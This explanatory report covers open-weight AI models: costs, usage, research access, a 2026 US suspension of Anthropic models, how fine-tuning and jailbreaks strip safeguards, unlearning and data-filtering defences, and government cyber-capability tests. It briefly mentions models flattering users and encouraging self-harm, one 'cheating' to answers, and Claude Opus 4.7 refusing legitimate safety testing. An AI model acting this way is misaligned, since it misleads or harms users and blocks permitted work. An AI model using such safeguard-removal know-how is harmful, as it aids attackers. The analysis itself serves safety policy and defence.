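A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. DeepSeek V4 Pro's output cost $0.87 per million tokens, compared with $3.15 for GLM-5.1, but DeepSeek's run cost almost three times as much. At the listed prices, it must have produced at least eight times as much text. Zhang and colleagues ran all the models through OpenRouter, so these costs are what hosts charge. A hospital that wanted to keep its patients' data in-house would have to pay for its own hardware.

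### How many people use open-weight models

Lambert and Brand counted 2.04 billion downloads of the models they tracked by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion, including 942 million for Qwen, while American models had 723 million and European models 163 million. China had overtaken the United States only in the summer of 2025.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, however. Automated software tests may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds one download to the count. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. The figures are therefore better evidence about small models than about those near the frontier.

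OpenRouter counts the tokens that models process, which is closer to actual use. In Nagle and Yue's 2025 data, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens, and ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors* puts their share of revenue at 96%. By June 2026, open-weight models were processing 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be assigned to an open or a closed model, according to Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. The two token counts may include different models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

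Hosting companies have also grown very large. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, which specialises in hosting open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. OpenAI's API was handling about half that daily volume at the end of March.

### Why many users still pay for closed models

Open-weight models can have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. If they processed 69.1% of tokens at prices 87% below those of closed models, closed models would still account for about 77% of spending. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they are mostly developers who chose a service that makes switching easy. Its data don't include companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion in August 2026.

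Nagle and Yue estimated that switching from closed to open models wherever an open one was both cheaper and better would cut average spending by more than 70%, saving about $25 billion a year worldwide. Probably only part of that money is wasted, because benchmark scores and prices leave out the cost of switching, legal and security reviews, and the value of a responsive supplier. Some buyers don't know how good open models have become, but the data don't show how much of the spending this explains.

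*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that price was only weakly related to how much people used a model. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If that relationship held for larger differences, an 87% lower price would be associated with only about 11% to 15% more use. But this compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it doesn't show how use would change if one model got cheaper and nothing else changed. The study's general finding is more convincing. People tend to use closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for large amounts of less valuable work.

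Experts may prefer closed models even when open ones do as well on their tests. Cloutier and colleagues still use Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own set of benchmarks. They say this is because Anthropic has built better products around its model, such as the coding tool Claude Code, and because public benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work, as open models' larger lag on private tests also suggests.

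### Research that needs the weights

Researchers using a closed model's API can see its answers, but not the calculations inside the network that produced them. Interpretability research studies those calculations, so it usually needs the weights. In a pilot for Laubrock's study of German texts, four closed models classified AI-written chat messages as the work of a person or an AI. No model classified more than 16% of the messages as AI-written under any wording of the question. Laubrock could record the models' answers and stated confidence, but couldn't check whether their internal calculations distinguished AI-written from human-written text.

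Open weights let Laubrock examine what happens inside six models as they read a text. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, and Laubrock trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a person or an AI had written the text. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and often reversed them. The models therefore contained the information but didn't use it properly when they answered.

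Laubrock then compared each base model with its post-trained version. On average, the models' answers distinguished the two kinds of text less well after post-training. For two of the models, the developers had published the weights after every training stage, so Laubrock could trace the change to fine-tuning on example answers. Laubrock also joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another and found that the lower layers were responsible for the change. Post-training improved the answers on a different task, judging whether statements containing "not" were true.

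None of this would have been possible through an ordinary API. Many developers of open-weight models publish only the final weights, which would have let Laubrock use probes but not trace the change from stage to stage. Research on training data needs a fully open model such as Olmo 3.

When a model's weights are public, outside auditors don't need the developer's permission to test it, and another team can repeat the test years later on exactly the same model. Audits of a model's behaviour often don't need the weights, though. The cancer study tested closed and open models in the same way, and developers can give auditors special access, as Anthropic did when the US government, Britain's AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards.

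Researchers already use open-weight models heavily. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of the 2026 scientific papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one, and Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of that use. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family. Many researchers may have chosen open models only because they were cheap or for comparison, so these figures don't measure how much research needs the weights.

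### A copy that stays the same

A hospital that has tested and approved a model wants it to keep behaving as it did in the tests. Newer versions aren't always better for a particular job. In the cancer study, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.158 on the guideline questions, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.230. The older model stopped to request more evidence 155 times, and the newer one 4 times. Developers of closed models usually keep old versions available for a while, but they decide when to retire them. A hospital that has downloaded a model can decide for itself when to replace it.

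But a fixed copy gets out of date. Its answers won't reflect new drugs or guidelines unless the hospital fine-tunes it or includes the new documents in its input. Somebody also has to maintain the software around it.

Governments have a similar interest in models that nobody can take away. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government that holds a model's weights doesn't depend on the vendor's policies or finances. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that open-weight models become more valuable when access to closed ones is uncertain. Both papers appeared before or around the same time as the clearest test of this argument.

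### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

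Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government cut off Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic tested the same task on other models and found that several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also identify the flaws. The government therefore cut off Fable 5 over something people could already do with Kimi K2.7, which nobody could withdraw because its weights were public.

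European officials reacted within days. News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) quotes the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, calling Europe an economic opportunity and "not a security risk". Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026) reports that France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs saw the suspension as a warning sign, and describes fears of an American "kill switch". Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reports that leaders at the G7 summit in Évian discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to get around the block.

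The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, but with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

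The suspension confirms the main claim of the dependence argument, that a government can cut off foreign users of a closed model almost immediately and that neither the users nor their own governments can do much about it. Someone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could have kept using it throughout the suspension. The Stimson Center concludes that other countries may now turn to Chinese models, and also criticises access restrictions for concentrating power in a few companies and agencies.

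But the suspension is weak evidence of how much harm such a cut-off does, because it lasted less than three weeks and the models were so new that few customers can have depended on them. Most people could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or use GPT-5.5. Open weights would matter much more if Washington restricted all the leading American models at once, or for a long time, which its request to OpenAI makes easier to imagine.

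Open weights give a country only partial independence. A country that switches from Claude to Kimi can keep the current version forever, but it depends on Kimi's developer, Moonshot, for the next one. If Moonshot changed its licence or stopped publishing weights, the old copy would be far behind the frontier within a year or so. The country also needs chips to run the model, and the best ones come from Nvidia, whose exports the US government controls.

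## Why safeguards come off and what can be built into the weights

When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5, it added a filter that covered every user at once. Moonshot could not have done the same for Kimi K2.7, because people who had already downloaded the model would not have to install a safer version.

### Which safeguards remain after download

A company that hosts its own model can use several safeguards against harmful answers. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests. It can also run classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers. Its staff and software can look for suspicious patterns across many conversations and ban the accounts behind them. If someone gets past these safeguards, the company can change any of them.

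| Safeguard | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stays in the weights, but further training can undo it |
| Input and output classifiers | Work only if whoever runs the model chooses to run them too |
| Monitoring | The developer sees nothing, though a hosting company may |
| Account bans | Only a hosting company has accounts to ban |
| Later fixes | Reach only people who install the new version |

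*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show what developers lose when they can't fix a model after release. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when the paper came out.

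Hosting companies can put some of these safeguards back. Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A bank could use it to keep customers from misusing its chatbot. The classifier won't stop a group that runs its own copy of a model, and renting enough chips to run Kimi K3 costs only about $48 an hour.

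### Why further training undoes refusals

In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until a refusal becomes its most probable answer to such requests. But most of the knowledge from pretraining stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a minimal "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

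Undoing refusals takes much less training than teaching a model a subject. Refusing is one general behavior, and a little further training can weaken it across many topics at once, whereas virology consists of thousands of separate facts. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly undone safety training within dozens of steps, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a clinic that adapts a model to its own notes may remove some safeguards without meaning to.

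*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, as much as renting the servers for Kimi K3 for 25 hours. Only one person has to pay this, because they can then share the altered weights with everyone else. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Many users wouldn't even need an altered model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the original model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

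Closed models have weaknesses of this kind too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak once it learns of it and ban people who keep trying new ones, whereas someone altering an open-weight model has to remove its safeguards only once.

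### What GLM-5.2 shipped with

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested how Zhipu's GLM-5.2 responded to requests for help with offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which can be used for both medicine and weapons. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of the tasks. Its abilities were only a few months behind those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Zhipu had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

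Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Such strict refusals protect well against attackers, but they also block legitimate safety work like SaferAI's. A company testing its own network would presumably meet the same refusals unless Anthropic gave it special access.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a somewhat milder conclusion about GLM-5.2. It finished its assessment on 8 July 2026, three weeks after the release, and judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2. CAISI called the safeguards mixed. They allowed help with developing exploits (programs that use a security flaw to break into a system) and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did, but GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI's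 wording suggests that GLM-5.2 did block some biological questions, so SaferAI's result probably depends partly on which tasks it chose.

CAISI tested only attacks through prompts, and it notes that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. Better refusals in GLM-5.2 would therefore have protected mainly against people who use it through an app or a hosting provider, or who don't know how to find an altered copy. Careful training of an open-weight model may do little more than add the $1,200 in Vonk's estimate to a capable attacker's costs.

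### Unlearning and tamper-resistant fine-tuning

Since anyone can undo refusals, researchers have tried to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Unlearning methods try to do this after pretraining. Two well-known methods, circuit breaking and RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), train the model to scramble its layers' outputs on text about an unwanted topic and to keep them unchanged on other text. If this works, the model can no longer answer questions about, say, dangerous viruses, even when it doesn't refuse.

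Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to restore what the developer removed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, measure it as a recovery time:

recovery time = the smallest number of updates t for which loss(t) ≤ ε

Here loss(t) is how badly the model predicts the dangerous material after t updates, and ε is the level at which the attacker counts as successful. The recovery time depends on the attack, so a guarantee has to hold against the fastest attack available. A defence's inventors can test it only against the attacks they think of, so they often overestimate the recovery time.

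Papers that introduce an unlearning defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack these defences, even the best last only several hundred steps. Some defences fail without any attack. When O'Brien and colleagues took a model that had gone through circuit breaking and fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the dangerous knowledge quickly came back, because circuit breaking had blocked the model's access to the knowledge without erasing it.

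In tamper-resistant fine-tuning, the developer simulates attacks on the model during training and adjusts the weights so that these attacks achieve little. The best-known version, TAR, takes a lot of compute. In independent tests, it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. One likely reason for the weak resistance is that developers have trained models against only a narrow range of attacks. Casper and colleagues think a wider range might help, but that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove permanently after pretraining.

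### Filtering biological threats out of the training text

*Deep Ignorance* tested the simpler idea of never teaching the model the dangerous material. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, Britain's AISI and Oxford trained several models from scratch, varying only the training text and safeguards. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion in pretraining on web text from DCLM and 50 billion in midtraining. By the 6ND rule, that is about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model, roughly 1/1,600 of the compute needed to train a model like Llama 3.1 405B.

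The filter has two stages. In the first, software searches each document for terms from a list that Llama 3.3 70B compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on dual-use biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, pass immediately. In the second, a small classifier separates the remaining documents into dangerous ones and harmless ones that use the same terms. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips and used less than 1% of the compute needed to train a model.

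The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. A milder version applied the classifier only to the midtraining data and removed 5.0% of it. This means the classifier classified almost half of the midtraining documents caught by the keyword search as harmless.

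The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on facts related to biological threats. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge and are not dangerous themselves. Models can do well on this test without that knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a harder version, they also had the model judge each answer without seeing the others.

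On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking lowered the unfiltered model's score even further. Filtering had no measurable effect on general ability, which the researchers tested with exam questions in 53 subjects outside the filtered field and with tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

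For their main result, O'Brien and colleagues attacked the weights by fine-tuning the models on the kind of scientific text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, didn't restore any biological knowledge, because the weights contained little of it.

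Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that is about $70, so compute is hardly an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and recruit experts to assemble good material on truly dangerous topics. That would stop most individuals, but probably not a government or a wealthy group. The barrier would also fail if anyone who had paid for the data shared the retrained model.

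### When the knowledge is in the prompt

A model can use a fact it didn't learn in training if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. Filtering had removed facts about biology from the models, but they could still read an abstract supplied with the question and answer well.

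Circuit breaking did prevent this, because it scrambles the model's processing of the topic wherever the text comes from. A model with both safeguards was therefore better protected than a model with only one. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract, all the defences failed.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single abstract, but less so for an agent that searches for hundreds of papers, works out which ones matter and combines them into a plan. Experts are better than laypeople at finding answers in their own field, so a model that lacks knowledge of biology may also be worse at such searches. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

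### A 2026 challenge to Deep Ignorance

Rosati and colleagues went back to the released *Deep Ignorance* models and found that a small, cheap change to a model's weights can greatly alter how fast it learns. The change leaves the model's answers exactly as they were. They fine-tuned altered and unaltered versions on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates, three times each, and measured accuracy on the training questions and on questions they had held back:

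| Model | Training questions | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, altered to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, altered to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, the altered filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. The team also made the unfiltered model look about as resistant as the filtered one without removing any text. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance.

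The results don't fully support that conclusion. A model can memorise the questions it trains on, so the held-back questions are the better measure, and on those the altered filtered model was still 6 points behind, though with only three runs this could be chance. It was also compared with an unfiltered model at its normal speed, which an attacker could presumably increase too. Some of the accuracy may come from shortcuts such as choosing the longest answer. None of these runs repeats the original attack, which used far more updates and trained on scientific text.

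Rosati and colleagues give a stronger reason not to treat the 10,000 steps as a guarantee. They prove mathematically that a model containing no information about the dangerous data can still learn it quickly, and they construct an artificial example that does so in a single update. Filtering probably makes dangerous knowledge harder to restore, but nobody can yet guarantee how much harder.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

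The newest approach adds active suppression to filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical text out of FineWeb-Edu and trained models of 113 million to 1 billion parameters on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the removed documents with the training objective reversed, which made the model worse at predicting them.

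To test the result, they fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a medical database, until it predicted such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. For the largest models, this took:

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
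| Filtering out individual medical words and word parts | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Suppression's advantage over plain filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. General ability hardly suffered, but the models got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. Unlearning after pretraining helped little at any size.

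The barrier is still tiny in absolute terms. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or half a minute on one chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Those 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning to 0.08% of the pretraining token count, the suppressed model was no worse at medical questions than the one trained without individual medical words.

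Even the highest of these token counts is less than a hundredth of the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but they aren't directly comparable. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specific facts. Medicine also overlaps heavily with the biology that was still in the training text. DETER is good evidence that suppression works better during pretraining than afterwards, at least in small models. It is unclear whether it would withstand a determined attacker on a large model, particularly since Glarou and Jaggi didn't test it against the kind of change that Rosati and colleagues made.

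### Does filtering work in larger models?

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and results from small models are mixed on whether filtering works better as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. But in Glarou and Jaggi's tests, undoing plain filtering took slightly fewer tokens in the largest model than in the smallest (0.10 million against 0.13 million). Filtering may leave larger models with a bigger gap in the removed subject but still let them relearn it just as quickly.

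The one example from a widely used model is OpenAI's gpt-oss, where a study cited by Casper and colleagues found that filtering training data was ineffective. It is hard to tell why, because developers rarely disclose how much text they removed or how they chose it.

A larger training set also makes small filtering errors matter more. If a filter misses one token in 100,000, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens will contain 150 million tokens of dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a dataset of about that size, going through it twice. Models probably learn less from scattered fragments than from a concentrated set of papers, but the Bitter Lesson study found that large enough models can learn even from scrambled pages.

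Stricter filters would catch more, but developers of the largest models have a reason to prefer looser ones because they can run short of fresh training text. Losing 8% of documents to a safety filter matters little if there is plenty of text to replace them, but these developers may not have it, and the lost documents include a lot of good science. Adding a classifier as a second stage recovers about half of the lost documents. Even so, a company that filters carefully could end up with a weaker model for medicine and biology than a less careful competitor.

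The filter also has to cover every later stage of training. A developer that removes virology from the web text and then midtrains on unfiltered scientific papers, or distils from a teacher model that knows virology, may put the knowledge back. Developers often discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, when they may have to start again.

### What filtering can't remove

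Filtering training data seems to work best for whole fields of precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a limited set of documents. It has worked poorly for controlling behaviour. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no special knowledge to produce insults or agree to a harmful request, and that it may need to have seen toxic text to recognise what it should refuse.

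Hacking is harder to filter out than virology because much of it is ordinary programming. Someone who can find and fix a flaw in a program knows most of what it takes to exploit it. A filter on web pages also wouldn't have stopped GLM-5.3 from getting better at hacking through practice in training environments. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether models can work out dangerous things from harmless text. If they can, filtering will help less as models get better at reasoning.

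Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences rather than ordinary text, have a clearer category of training data to remove. Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how much of the filter's effect this reversed, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

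Even if filtering works, it could also help censors. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that the same technique can suppress any information that somebody doesn't want people to have. For example, a government could order developers to filter out accounts of a massacre. Filtering a public dataset would also affect every model that others train on it, perhaps without their knowledge. The more tamper-resistant the method, the harder it would be for users to restore the missing history, even though the ability to correct a model is one of the main benefits of open weights. This is a good reason to publish a general description of what a filter removes, but a weak reason to teach every model about biological weapons.

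### False facts and partial releases

Researchers have also tried teaching models false information about dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then added the rewritten versions to the midtraining data. This slowed later attacks slightly at best and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The team suspects the false documents made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better. A convincing set of false beliefs would have to be consistent across thousands of documents, and it could also mislead honest users.

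A developer could also keep some control by publishing most of the model's layers and running the rest on its own server, so that nobody can use the model without connecting to it. The developer could then still monitor use and ban accounts, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and nobody knows how much of a large model the developer would have to withhold. The constant exchange between the user's computer and the server also slows the model down. The developer could instead encrypt the weights so that the model runs only on inputs the developer has processed, but this currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Casper and colleagues see such schemes as possible steps before a full release, since users who can't run the whole model themselves don't have an open-weight model in the usual sense.

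## Cyberattack and defence

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program can fix it or use it to break in, so a model that is good at finding flaws can help both defenders and attackers. The developer of a closed model can block attackers from using it, but nobody can block a group that runs an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 on its own servers.

Between July and October 2026, three governments, Anthropic and several research teams tested how much such a group could do. Their tests ranged from short puzzles to attacks on a browser with 200 million users. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 got the best results of any open-weight model, and in some tests it came close to the closed model that Anthropic had held back from the public in April.

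### Seventy short tasks

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, is the British government's first public comparison. AISI gave each model 70 tasks that test single skills, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. The 18 easiest suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The eight hardest normally require more than ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task, each of up to 2.5 million tokens.

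GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older, at every level of difficulty, though the comparison at the expert level is rough because it had only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. With its longer exercises included, AISI now put the lag at 4 to 7 months.

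AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. While it lasts, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. But a past lag doesn't predict the next one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before those jumps.

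### A simulated company network

A real attack takes many steps, and an attacker who fails at one of them may get no further. AISI tests models on simulated attacks of this kind. One simulation, The Last Ones, has a company network of about 20 computers and takes 32 steps from first access to the final goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

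GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. If it lost track of the plan, general improvement at long tasks would solve the problem without extra training in hacking.

AISI and the US government's CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

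An attacker can also keep trying. If each run has a 10% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is:

P = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

This passes 90% at 22 runs. Against a real company, though, the first few failures would probably set off alarms.

The simulated network has no alarms and nobody watching for intruders, and its designers built a route through it. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody has given it a way in. The test is not evidence that it could do the same to a well-defended bank. AISI also considers these exercises weaker evidence than the 70 short tasks because there are fewer of them. However, AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

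GLM-5.3 came out too late for these tests, but the security company Irregular tried it on 13 scenarios drawn from real incidents. The model had to choose its own route through a simulated network and recover when something failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate assessment. The scenarios weren't identical, but the large difference suggests that closed models are still well ahead in long attacks.

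### What an attempt costs

At the developers' listed prices, a full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so real costs may differ.

An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run, but they would achieve little if all of them stalled at the same step. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier in hacking. Low prices help more with tasks a cheap model can already do reliably. On short tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. A criminal repeating the same fairly simple job against thousands of targets would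 save a lot of money by using the cheaper model.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

GLM-5.3 came much closer to the leading closed models in building exploits. Several testers measured this with ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Software then runs the exploit and checks what it achieved, from a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of all possible achievements across the 41 flaws that the model reached.

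The first American results come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is Zhipu's name outside China. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 added British and American results later in July. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 in October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

| Model | Weights | First American test | Joint test | Japanese test |
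|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 21.4% | 24% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | open | – | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 38.1% | – | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 40.7% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | open | – | – | 52.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 57.2% | – | – |

Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest closed models in the joint test did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced four weeks after Kimi K3, did so on seven in the Japanese test. Its 41 attempts cost about $679 in total at listed prices, or $97 per successful exploit.

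In the Japanese institute's first measurement, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute checked its records and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 flaws, so nothing it built for them could count. The institute then changed three settings that affected how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 points, or 52.1%, and GLM-5.2's rose to 3.37. The institute couldn't tell which setting mattered most.

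A low score may therefore just mean that the tester set the model up badly. Anyone can keep improving the set-up for an open-weight model for years after its release, so a high score is much stronger evidence of the model's ability than a low one. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16, but it counted the best of three attempts at each flaw, whereas the Japanese institute made only one.

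A high score on ExploitBench doesn't mean that a model can break into Chrome. The benchmark runs V8 by itself, without the browser's other protections. The flaws are also public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them, or even exploits for them.

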